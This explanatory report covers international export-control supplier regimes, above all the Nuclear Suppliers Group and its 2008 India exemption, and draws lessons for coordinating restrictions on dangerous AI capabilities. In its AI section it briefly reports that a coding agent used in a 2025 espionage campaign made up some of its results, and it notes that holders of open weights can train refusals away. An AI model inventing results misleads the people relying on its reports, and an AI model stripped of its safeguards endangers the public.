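# Supplier coordination regimes for restricting dangerous AI model capabilities

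## What supplier regimes are and why suppliers undercut one another

A supplier regime is an informal group of countries that make or trade the same sensitive goods and coordinate which exports they license and which they refuse. Most of the goods are dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or pieces of know-how with both civilian and weapons uses. The same steel vessel can make a pesticide or the ingredients of a nerve agent. A country that refuses to sell such a vessel achieves little if the buyer can order it from a competitor abroad, and governments set up supplier regimes to deal with that problem. The Australian Department of Defence lists four major ones:

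- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 and has 48 members, covers nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, as well as dual-use items that could help a bomb programme.
- The Australia Group, which dates from 1985 and consists of 42 countries and the European Union, covers chemicals, pathogens, toxins and the equipment for turning them into weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries formed in 1987 and which now has 35 members, covers rockets and drones, above all those that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.
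- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 members, covers conventional arms and more than 1,000 dual-use items, from special materials to information security products.

The four regimes have overlapping but different memberships. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

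### From a common list to a shared refusal

A regime's work starts with a control list of items whose export needs a licence under each member's national law. Members adopt the list by consensus, so a single objection can keep an item off. Each government then writes the list into its own regulations, so a Norwegian company, for example, breaks Norwegian law if it exports a listed item without a licence. The regime itself issues no licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states on its website that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply.

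A licence requirement is much milder than a ban. Officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk of resale. The Australia Group Secretariat describes the process as monitoring, with exports refused only where officials have a particular concern about diversion to weapons. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are stricter. They have a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, but they absolutely prohibit only the export of production facilities for such systems.

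Any list has gaps, and a determined buyer can exploit them. Members therefore also apply a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or its government tells it, that the item may contribute to a weapons programme.

The no-undercut rule deals with competing suppliers. Suppose officials in one member country refuse to let a firm ship a reactor vessel to a certain chemical company. They send the other members a confidential notice of the refusal, called a denial notification. If the chemical company then tries a firm in a second member country, officials there must consult the first government before they approve an "essentially identical" export. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) define that term narrowly, as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar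 specifications and performance, going to the same consignee. The duty to consult lapses if the first refusal expires or the first government rescinds it. It does not apply to refusals under a catch-all control.

This is a duty to consult, and the second government may still approve the sale afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses dual-use exports, confirms that the nuclear, missile and Australia Group regimes all have such a policy. The founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) sets a weaker rule. A government that approves what another member refused in the previous three years need only notify the others within 60 days, by which time the goods may have left.

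These regimes are not legally binding between states. The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat describes its members' decisions as "politically binding". A government that breaks its promise risks its standing with the other members, but no court can hold it to that promise. The Australia Group's guidelines leave every export to the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The missile regime has no provisions for verifying compliance, and its members discuss any doubts bilaterally. The rules have legal force only at the national level, where each government can punish its own exporters. Governments can therefore join without ratifying a treaty, but a member that breaks its commitments faces only the others' displeasure and whatever each of them decides to do about it.

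### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppliers were concerned about commercial rivalry from the beginning. When fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree how they would handle nuclear exports, they wanted rules "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to a text in a handbook from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). An example with invented numbers shows why rivalry is a problem and why its solution depends on how much harm the suppliers expect.

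Two suppliers can sell an item to one buyer. If only one sells, it earns 6. If both sell, they split the business and earn 3 each. If the buyer gets the item from anyone, each supplier suffers a harm, because the weapon threatens them both. The table gives one supplier's result for a harm of 4 and then 8.

| | The other refuses | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 4: refuse | 0 | −4 |
| Harm of 4: sell | 2 | −1 |
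| Harm of 8: refuse | 0 | −8 |
| Harm of 8: sell | −2 | −5 |

When the harm is 4 and the other supplier refuses, selling brings 6 − 4 = 2 and refusing brings 0. If the other supplier sells, the buyer gets the item anyway, so selling brings 3 − 4 = −1 and refusing brings −4. Selling is the better choice in both cases, so both suppliers sell and end up at −1, although they would have had 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information does not solve it, because a supplier that is certain the other will refuse still gains by selling. A penalty for selling can solve it. A penalty of at least 2 removes the gain from selling alone, and a penalty above 3 makes refusing the better choice whatever the other supplier does.

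With a harm of 8, a supplier's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to refuse, it does better to refuse too (0 against −2). If it expects the other to sell, it does better to sell as well (−5 against −8), since the harm will happen anyway and it may as well have half the money. Let *p* be the probability that the other supplier refuses. Refusing then yields −8(1 − *p*) on average and selling yields −2*p* − 5(1 − *p*), so refusing is better once *p* is above 0.6. For any harm *H* greater than 6, the threshold is 3/(*H* − 3), which falls to one third when the harm is 12, so suppliers need less trust in each other to refuse when the harm is greater. Denial notifications and consultations may be enough on their own in these cases, because they give each supplier grounds to believe that the other is refusing.

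Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a game of this type between AI companies, in which cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe development. They identify five conditions that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects alone, and a large shared loss if all defect. In the table, raising the harm from 4 to 8 eliminates the gain from defecting alone and increases the shared loss, but it also worsens the outcome for a supplier that refuses while the other sells. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled the problem with evolutionary game theory and concluded that coordination is most likely to succeed in small groups, when cooperating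 requires little sacrifice and the participants see a high risk of failure. Regimes that began with a handful of major suppliers fit that description fairly well.

The table counts only the harm a supplier expects to bear itself, which can be far smaller than the harm to the world. A firm that sells a reactor vessel keeps the money and suffers little if a distant country builds a weapon, but its government has more to fear. Licensing moves the decision from the firm, which is probably playing the first game, to a government that may be playing the second. Askell and colleagues see a similar gap in AI, where a company can lose no more than it can pay and so may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more.

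Governments also differ in how much harm they expect from a sale. One that regards the buyer as an ally may expect none. The penalty for that supplier would have to exceed 6, the whole value of the contract, and no amount of shared information would help. The Congressional Research Service (2006) similarly writes that the success of Wassenaar's controls on conventional arms depends on suppliers giving up sales that would benefit them politically or financially.

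Repeated competition somewhat discourages undercutting. Suppliers meet the same competitors year after year, so one that undercuts the others today can expect them to stop holding back tomorrow. Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid AI progress would weaken this threat, because the contest would be closer to a single round.

### What an AI supplier supplies

An AI developer can supply a capability in several ways, and they differ in how much control it keeps.

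A supplier can hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Developers normally rely on model safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities. Filters and monitoring that run on the developer's own computers are not included with the weights, and a new holder can train the refusals away. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress that anyone with enough computing power can run such a model independently of the developer. They compare the problem with American export restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software. In the two-supplier example, publishing weights amounts to selling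 to every buyer at once, and no supplier can undo that by refusing to sell later.

Hosted access means using a model on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, without receiving the weights. The host can see requests, block some of them, close an account or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, switched off two models for all users after an American export order. Lawyers had long treated hosted access differently from supplying the weights. The first American export controls on models covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Biden administration issued these controls in January 2025, and its successor rescinded them that May. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that remote use of American software from abroad had not generally counted as an export, so the June 2026 order went further than existing doctrine.

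A supplier can also help someone else build a model by providing chips, data, methods or experienced engineers. Hosted access can help too, through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A customer who never receives the weights may still collect enough outputs to improve a rival model.

The relevant capabilities are those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A biological capability is the ability to give someone expert help with producing or spreading a dangerous pathogen, which would otherwise require long training or a skilled colleague. Much of the same knowledge is used in vaccine research. A cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in software, write programs that exploit them and work through a computer network with little human direction.

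People have already used AI cyber capabilities for both attack and defence. Woodward and Rogoyski recount an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty targets. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent made up some of its results, so people had to check them. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it.

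More than one supplier can offer such abilities, though not at the same level. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which the testers ran with some of their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A buyer whom the leading developers turn away can therefore go to another supplier, though for now the product will be weaker.

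### Three questions for every regime

*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of export controls by the US National Academies, tied the effectiveness of shared controls to a regime's membership, goals and targets, and mechanisms. Three narrower questions make it possible to compare a nuclear regime with a hypothetical one for AI.

Suppliers must agree on what to restrict before they can jointly refuse to sell it. In 1991 and 1992, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council tried and failed to restrain arms sales to the Middle East. The Congressional Research Service attributes the failure to disagreement over which weapons they could sell and to whom.

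The missile regime can define its threshold in kilograms and kilometres. The AI counterpart is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires extra protection. Someone has to decide when a threshold needs to change because it catches harmless products or misses dangerous ones, and the other suppliers have to accept the new one.

Some suppliers outside a regime cooperate voluntarily. An adherent is a state that follows a regime's guidelines and lists without being a member, although nobody in the nuclear regime verifies such a pledge, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Other outsiders are free-riders, which benefit from others' restraint while selling or releasing what those suppliers hold back. In the two-supplier example, one free-rider is enough for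 the buyer to get the item, and the supplier that refused bears the harm without the income.

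## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote and revised its lists

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Canada had agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, which is partly why the reactor was not under international inspection. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs from British archives how the main nuclear exporters responded.

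The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, already restricted nuclear exports. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and treats every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its parties may export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the agency. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce such material, but the treaty does not list that equipment. Fifteen states that met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 wrote such a list. They became known as the Zangger Committee, after their Swiss chairman.

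The committee's list was short, and it was based on a treaty that France, West Germany, India and Pakistan had not ratified. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that this link to the treaty made the committee's approach unacceptable to exporters such as France. The United States therefore wanted a new forum independent of the treaty.

### Seven suppliers in London

The Americans invited only the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, because they thought a small group was more likely to agree. When the seven met in London in 1975, they settled quickly on a list of nuclear technologies, and nobody objected to requiring IAEA safeguards on what they sold.

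The suppliers disagreed about how far the inspections should reach. The narrower rule required a buyer to admit inspectors only to what it had imported, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor while building an uninspected one next to it. The broader rule, known as full-scope IAEA safeguards, required the buyer to open every nuclear facility in the country to inspectors.

By September 1975 the British counted four of the seven in favour of the broader rule and two more that would go along if France did. France would not accept it. It regarded the treaty as discriminatory, and had told Washington at the outset that it would not agree to create any institution. French officials were willing to harmonise rules only to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries caused by a desire to gain commercial advantage", and would not let a common rule decide which countries France could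 sell to.

British officials suggested a way round this, which they called contamination, under which any facility that inspected material passed through would itself come under inspection. The Americans doubted that France would accept it, but hoped the French would dislike it enough to settle for requiring full-scope IAEA safeguards on only the most sensitive exports. That also failed, and in late November 1975 France accepted guidelines without the broader rule.

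These guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. A government that wanted to import a listed item had to:

- promise not to use it for any nuclear explosion
- accept IAEA safeguards on it
- protect nuclear material and facilities against theft and attack
- obtain the supplier's consent before enriching uranium above 20 per cent in an imported plant
- give assurances about passing the item on to a third country.

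The suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, either of which can yield the material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

The suppliers had meant to keep their work secret, but the press learned of it, and companies could hardly comply with rules they had never seen. In September 1977 the group, which had grown to fifteen governments, decided to publish its guidelines. The IAEA issued them in February 1978.

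### How the trigger list works

The list attached to the guidelines is called the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Items qualify for the list if they are "especially designed or prepared", a phrase taken from the treaty. A pump built to circulate a reactor's primary coolant meets that test, but an ordinary industrial pump does not, whatever the buyer intends to do with it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes the list as illustrative, so it comes with definitions and worked examples to help officials interpret it.

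The group began with the Zangger Committee's list and added to it. The committee, which has 39 members, still keeps its own trigger list. It can list only material and equipment, because those are what the treaty covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also controls technology, such as designs and software.

During the 1980s the Zangger Committee kept working on its list while the Nuclear Suppliers Group left its own unchanged. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to catch up in 1992, when it amended its trigger list to bring it "into line with other international supplier controls", as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The two groups now coordinate their changes but have decided not to merge.

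### The years without meetings

After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, arguing that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. West Germany, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting.

The United States might have pressed the issue of full-scope IAEA safeguards, but President Carter's administration cared most about stopping reprocessing. It had already obtained what it most wanted from France, the cancellation of a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. It then launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and there was opposition to another suppliers' meeting before the study was finished. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had postponed the dispute over safeguards indefinitely.

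Pakistan meanwhile turned to enrichment. It was building gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotopes, and it needed inverters to drive them. An inverter controls the frequency of an electric motor's power supply. Lifts and many other ordinary machines use inverters, but a centrifuge needs one with an unusually high operating frequency. Inverters could not be on the trigger list because they were not designed especially for nuclear use.

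British officials knew in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. In 1978 they decided to put inverters under British export control, and they separately approached each of the other countries known to make them: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. They also approached six countries they thought could make them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

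Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods, but his own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. The British feared that Moscow, if involved, might exploit the affair to draw Pakistan closer, and they knew that France preferred informal contacts, so they might well have kept the inverters off the agenda even if the group had met. In 1981 the British tried the Zangger Committee instead, but it could only interpret the treaty's phrase about specially designed equipment, so the resulting measures were limited.

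### Iraq and the list of 1992

Iraq was a party to the treaty, so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted IAEA safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, it became clear that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme with imported equipment and materials.

Iraq had found a way around the trigger list. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, a large part of its effort went into acquiring unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed ones. Buying a finished centrifuge would have alerted the exporter's government. A machine tool that can shape centrifuge parts attracts much less attention, because factories all over the world order machine tools. A country with the right tools, materials and drawings can then make the listed item at home, out of sight of export officials.

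Iraq gave governments a reason to act quickly on a problem they already knew about. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said that the problem "was not suddenly discovered", though he credited the war with winning the support needed for an early agreement. A conference of treaty parties had also called in 1990 for better coordination on items outside the trigger list. CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, was dropping some nuclear-related goods from its own list, and France was moving toward joining the treaty, which it did in August 1992.

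The Netherlands hosted the first new meeting in The Hague in March 1991. Thorne's working group then met four times in nine months. At Interlaken in Switzerland, it agreed fully on more than 60 items, according to a summary of a British defence file, *Pages 262-264 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023). The British Ministry of Defence worried that members might apply the new rules to one another and make it harder to buy parts for Britain's nuclear weapons.

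Twenty-seven countries approved the result in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) publicly called it "the most important export control initiative of recent years". The dual-use list had about 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, an overview by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. The Warsaw meeting also set up the exchange of denial notifications for dual-use goods. Seventeen years after the first meeting in London, the group finally made full-scope IAEA safeguards a condition for supplying trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for reactor safety and existing contracts.

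A dual-use export does not carry the same automatic inspection requirement. Officials judge the risk case by case. Reitmann (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that they consider the stated use, whether the buyer has taken part in clandestine procurement, and whether the destination's export controls could prevent diversion.

### What a threshold looks like

The dual-use list identifies items by measurable properties, because dual-use items are usually designed for ordinary industrial work and can't be identified by their intended purpose. Unlike the trigger list, it is meant to be definitive, with narrow entries for items that are both "significant" and "controllable".

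Two entries that members revised in July 2023 show how this works. One covers tubes made of carbon fibre or similar materials, which can be used as the spinning rotors of gas centrifuges. The other covers columns that distil hydrogen at very low temperatures, one way of producing heavy water. The figures come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023).

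| Item and property | Before July 2023 | Since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite tube: inside diameter | 75 to 400 mm | 75 to 650 mm |
| Composite tube: wall thickness | no limit | 12 mm or less |
| Distillation column: operating temperature | 35 K (−238 °C) or less | 15 to 35 K |
| Distillation column: internal pressure | 0.5 to 5 MPa | 0.1 to 1 MPa |

An item needs a licence as a listed item only if it meets every condition in its entry. A carbon-fibre tube 500 mm across with a 5 mm wall was too wide for the old entry, but the new one covers it. The list no longer includes a tube 300 mm across with a 20 mm wall, because the wall is now too thick. The new wall limit lets officials ignore thick pipes and concentrate on thin-walled tubes, the kind that can serve as rotors.

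The entry for columns changed in a similar way. It now covers a column designed for a pressure of 0.2 MPa, which it previously did not, and no longer covers one designed only for 3 MPa. Members made this change to account for new ways of producing heavy water. To be listed, a column must also have an internal diameter of at least 30 cm and an effective length of at least 4 metres, which excludes small laboratory equipment.

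A good cut-off uses a property that the weapons use needs and most civilian uses do not, such as high frequency in inverters. Such a cut-off rarely separates the two groups perfectly, so whoever sets it has to weigh the risk of blocking civilian sales against the risk of supplying a weapons programme. In 1979 a British official explained that treating every sale as suspect would "seriously penalize British exports", but accepting every plausible explanation would let some goods through to a weapons programme.

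The current lists seem to leave most trade alone. Reitmann cites 2022 figures showing that export controls of all kinds covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports and that governments refused 0.04 per cent. Those figures do not measure how many dangerous sales fell just outside the lists.

The numbers in the lists are public, so buyers can read them too. The trigger-list controls on heavy water started at 1,000 kilograms. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) recounts that officials in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union, shipped heavy water abroad in quantities just below that limit until Moscow cracked down. Ten shipments of 990 kilograms would total 9.9 tonnes without any of them reaching the threshold. A limit on quantity works only if somebody adds up the orders, which is difficult when they go to suppliers in several countries.

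Buyers can also get around performance limits by ordering a machine slightly below the cut-off and accepting worse results, or by improving the machine after delivery. The group's main response to these tactics is the catch-all control, which its members adopted in 2004. But the control depends on someone suspecting the buyer, and a careful buyer will try to avoid suspicion.

### From a proposal to national law

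Changing a number on either list takes several steps. The group has no secretariat or general budget, so member governments volunteer to do much of the work. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website.

The Consultative Group, made up of diplomats and officials from the members' capitals, meets at least twice a year, usually in April and November. It refers technical questions to the Technical Experts Group, whose scientists and practitioners draft new entries, check whether old ones still make sense, and consider deletions. Reitmann explains that an item can become so widely available that controlling it is no longer feasible, even if it is still useful to a weapons programme. Some governments send a diplomat instead of an expert, and some do not attend regularly.

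The experts only recommend changes. The members decide by consensus at their annual plenary meeting, now held in July. The group then publishes each change on its website, and every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. Each government chooses which of the two publications to act on, according to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in New York in May. Writing a change into national law can take years. In August 2023 the American export licensing agency put a set of the group's decisions into national law with a rule called *Commerce Control List* (2023). Some of those decisions dated from June 2022 and others from June 2019, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*. An earlier American rule, *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the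 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), carried out one set of decisions nine years after members made them.

Delays like these create a temporary version of the undercutting problem. If one member adopts a new entry at once and another waits three years, a firm in the first country needs a licence for the item during that time while its competitor in the second does not. Denial notifications are of limited help, because officials in the second country may never see an order that requires no licence.

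### The review begun in 2010

Members had repeatedly revised parts of the lists since 1992. At their 2010 plenary in Christchurch, they decided to review both lists in full because technology, markets and security threats had changed. They gave the job to a temporary body, the Dedicated Meeting of Technical Experts.

The review took three years. Members approved a first batch of 26 technical proposals in 2012 and finished in Prague in 2013, having agreed to 54 amendments in all. They also created a permanent Technical Experts Group so that future updates would not have to wait for another general review.

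One amendment raised the maximum diameter of the gas centrifuges described in the trigger list from 400 to 650 mm. Nobody made the matching change to the dual-use entry for composite tubes, so for the next ten years the dual-use list did not cover the tubes a buyer could use to make the wider rotors. Iraq had exploited the same kind of gap, between a listed product and the unlisted goods needed to make it. Members closed the centrifuge gap in July 2023, and the IAEA published the new text on 21 April 2026. A government that waits for that publication had no cue to control the wider tubes until almost thirteen years after the review ended.

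The episode is a fair example of how slowly the group works. A comprehensive review by experts from dozens of countries missed a connection between two entries, and the correction then had to go through the ordinary procedure. Such errors and delays may do little damage with centrifuges, whose basic design changes slowly, but they would matter more for a technology that changes every few months.

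### List work since 2022

Russia and Ukraine are both members of the group, and Russia has remained a member since launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Every amendment needs consensus, so Russia could have blocked all of them.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed changes to the lists in June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 amendment dealt with turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. Members lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate, and added helium to the gases covered.

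Such changes are narrow and place little burden on any member, which probably helps explain why they still pass. In 2017 Hibbs expected the consensus rule and the detail of the guidelines to stop any single member from bending the rules in its favour, at least in the short term. The record of list changes since then is consistent with that. But the group's meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals a member has blocked, or how many were never made because an objection was expected.

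Information exchange has suffered more. Reitmann writes that it has diminished as geopolitical tensions have grown, because governments see little prospect of sharing sensitive information with members they regard as competitors. He does not single out Russia or give figures. The chair's statement after the July 2025 plenary, published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, says only that members "exchanged perspectives on the current global geopolitical environment".

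If Reitmann is right, the group can become less effective even if it keeps its lists accurate. Officials deciding which exports to refuse also need to know who is trying to buy what from whom, and they get much of that information from other members' denial notifications and intelligence.

It was different during the Cold War. An American official told Hibbs of an understanding with the Soviets "that we would keep our politics out" of the group. Both governments feared new nuclear powers and had client states to watch. They worked together when a West German exporter used false declarations to send Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan.

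Two other disputes are older than the war in Ukraine. One is over whether to share the group's denial notifications with the IAEA, which wants them because they could help it detect secret nuclear programmes. Some members fear that sharing them would expose commercial secrets, and the group has not reached a consensus.

The other dispute is over whether to admit India. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope IAEA safeguards, and India has sought membership since. Supporters argue that the group would be stronger with another nuclear-armed supplier as a member. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, that each new member makes consensus harder, and that admitting a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would contradict the group's principles. Pakistan has also applied. A new member needs the approval of every existing member, and neither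 country has obtained it.

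## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India and the sales to Pakistan

In 1992, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope IAEA safeguards a condition of supply, which closed most of the world's nuclear trade to India. The rule covers sales to every country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty recognises only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested a device in 1974 and tested again in 1998, so it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the rule even though it has nuclear weapons. Full-scope safeguards would require India to open every nuclear facility to inspectors, which it could not do without giving up its weapons programme.

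The guidelines allow a member to supply a country that lacks full-scope IAEA safeguards in two cases, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000). The member may supply items that are "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". It may also carry out agreements or contracts that it drew up on or before 3 April 1992 or, if it adopted the guidelines after that date, before it adopted them. In both cases the imports must still come under IAEA safeguards.

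### The American request

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. In December 2006 Congress agreed to let the president waive the parts of American law that prevented this, but only if the suppliers group first decided by consensus to exempt India from its own rules. Any one of the group's 45 members at the time could therefore block the deal.

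India offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards by 2014, including six that were already safeguarded. The eight reactors left out of the offer, India's enrichment plants, and most of its reprocessing would stay closed to inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012).

The exemption could have been a general rule. The National Interest's *Limiting the Damage* proposed one for India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states that had stayed outside the treaty. To qualify for American exports, a state would have to promise not to test nuclear weapons or make material for them, and accept IAEA safeguards on its civil facilities. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* recounts that American officials considered asking the group for an exemption based on criteria. But the United States, France and Russia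 all wanted to sell nuclear equipment to India, and they settled on an exemption for India alone, without criteria.

The first American draft, from March 2006, had two conditions. A government could sell only if it was satisfied that India continued to meet all its commitments, and members would keep striving for full-scope IAEA safeguards. India took the second condition to mean that it should eventually disarm and join the treaty. It demanded a "clean and unconditional" exemption, and the American draft of August 2008 dropped both conditions. Singh had just survived a confidence vote over the deal by 275 to 256, and an Indian official told the newspaper *The Hindu* that Singh had no room to accept conditions.

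### Three days in Vienna

NSG members discussed the August draft on the 21st and 22nd and proposed more than 50 amendments on the first day, according to leaks reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the calls for conditions on the exemption.

Bano (2013), in *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership*, groups the other main suppliers by their commercial interests. France, Russia and the United Kingdom strongly backed the exemption because they wanted Indian contracts. Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia were less enthusiastic but went along, largely because they feared that if they opposed the exemption and it passed anyway, India would give its business to other countries' firms.

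The group met again on 4 September to discuss a revised draft. The hardest question was what would happen if India tested another weapon. Ireland, Austria and New Zealand wanted trade to end automatically, as American law already required unless the president intervened. France and Russia resisted because they feared for their investments in India. India said it would reject any text with such a clause.

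At Germany's suggestion, the Indian foreign minister issued a public statement on 5 September. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) said India remained committed to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. On 4 September, a spokesman for the ruling Congress party had said India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it. Several governments later said Mukherjee's statement had persuaded them, although it contained no new commitments.

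Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested referring to the statement in the decision, and India agreed. Meanwhile, American officials telephoned the leaders of the countries still holding out. They also argued that there was less need to name India in restricting enrichment technology, because members were already negotiating a general rule that would deny it to any state outside the treaty. The group adopted the text on 6 September, and one diplomat told reporters that "complete silence" followed.

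The table compares what the critics had asked for with the statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008).

| Condition that some members wanted | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Trade ends if India tests a weapon | Members meet and consult if any of them thinks circumstances require it |
| No enrichment or reprocessing technology for India | The existing call for "restraint" in such exports continues to apply |
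| Regular review of India's compliance | Members report approved trigger-list transfers to one another at each annual plenary |
| India moves towards full-scope IAEA safeguards | Members want the "widest possible implementation" of the treaty's provisions and objectives |

Members may now send both trigger-list and dual-use items to Indian civil facilities that are under IAEA safeguards. The decision rests on Indian commitments, including a moratorium on nuclear tests, the separation of civil from military plants, and adherence to the group's guidelines. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But these countries spoke only for themselves, and the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out that any one member could block a collective decision to stop trade.

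### The arguments for and against

Two years before the vote, the American secretary of state made the case for the agreement to the Senate in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Rice, 2006). She argued that decades of restrictions "had no effect on India's development of nuclear weapons" and had only kept the country outside the system of controls. She said India would never accept a cap on its arsenal that did not also bind China and Pakistan, but an agreement would at least put more of its reactors under inspection. It would also create thousands of American jobs and bring the United States closer to a rising democratic power, she argued.

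ElBaradei (2006), then head of the IAEA, agreed, writing in *Rethinking Nuclear Safeguards* that treating India, Pakistan and Israel as outsiders was no longer a realistic way to bring them in. India had never joined the treaty and so had not violated it, and it had not helped others to get nuclear weapons. It also needed safe, modern reactors for a very large population.

Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He objected that India was getting the benefits of treaty membership in return for political promises, while it went on making bomb material and refused to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. India had also broken earlier peaceful-use agreements with Canada and the United States. This does not contradict ElBaradei, because those agreements were separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

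Kimball's other main objection was that importing uranium would free India's own supply for weapons. In a hypothetical example, a country mines 500 tonnes a year and uses 400 in its power reactors, leaving 100 for weapons. If it imports 400 tonnes for the reactors, it can use all 500 of its own for weapons, and inspectors would still find all the imported fuel in civilian use. Rice told the senators that nothing supplied under the agreement would add to India's military stockpile, but that does not answer the objection, because the extra bomb material would come from Indian mines.

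The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center published the argument that, because penalties for acquiring nuclear weapons are meant to make them less attractive, lifting the penalties signals to other governments that the weapons are worth having. A Federation of American Scientists commentary noted that supporters tended to focus on India and opponents on the global problem, although almost everyone wanted both better relations and fewer weapons.

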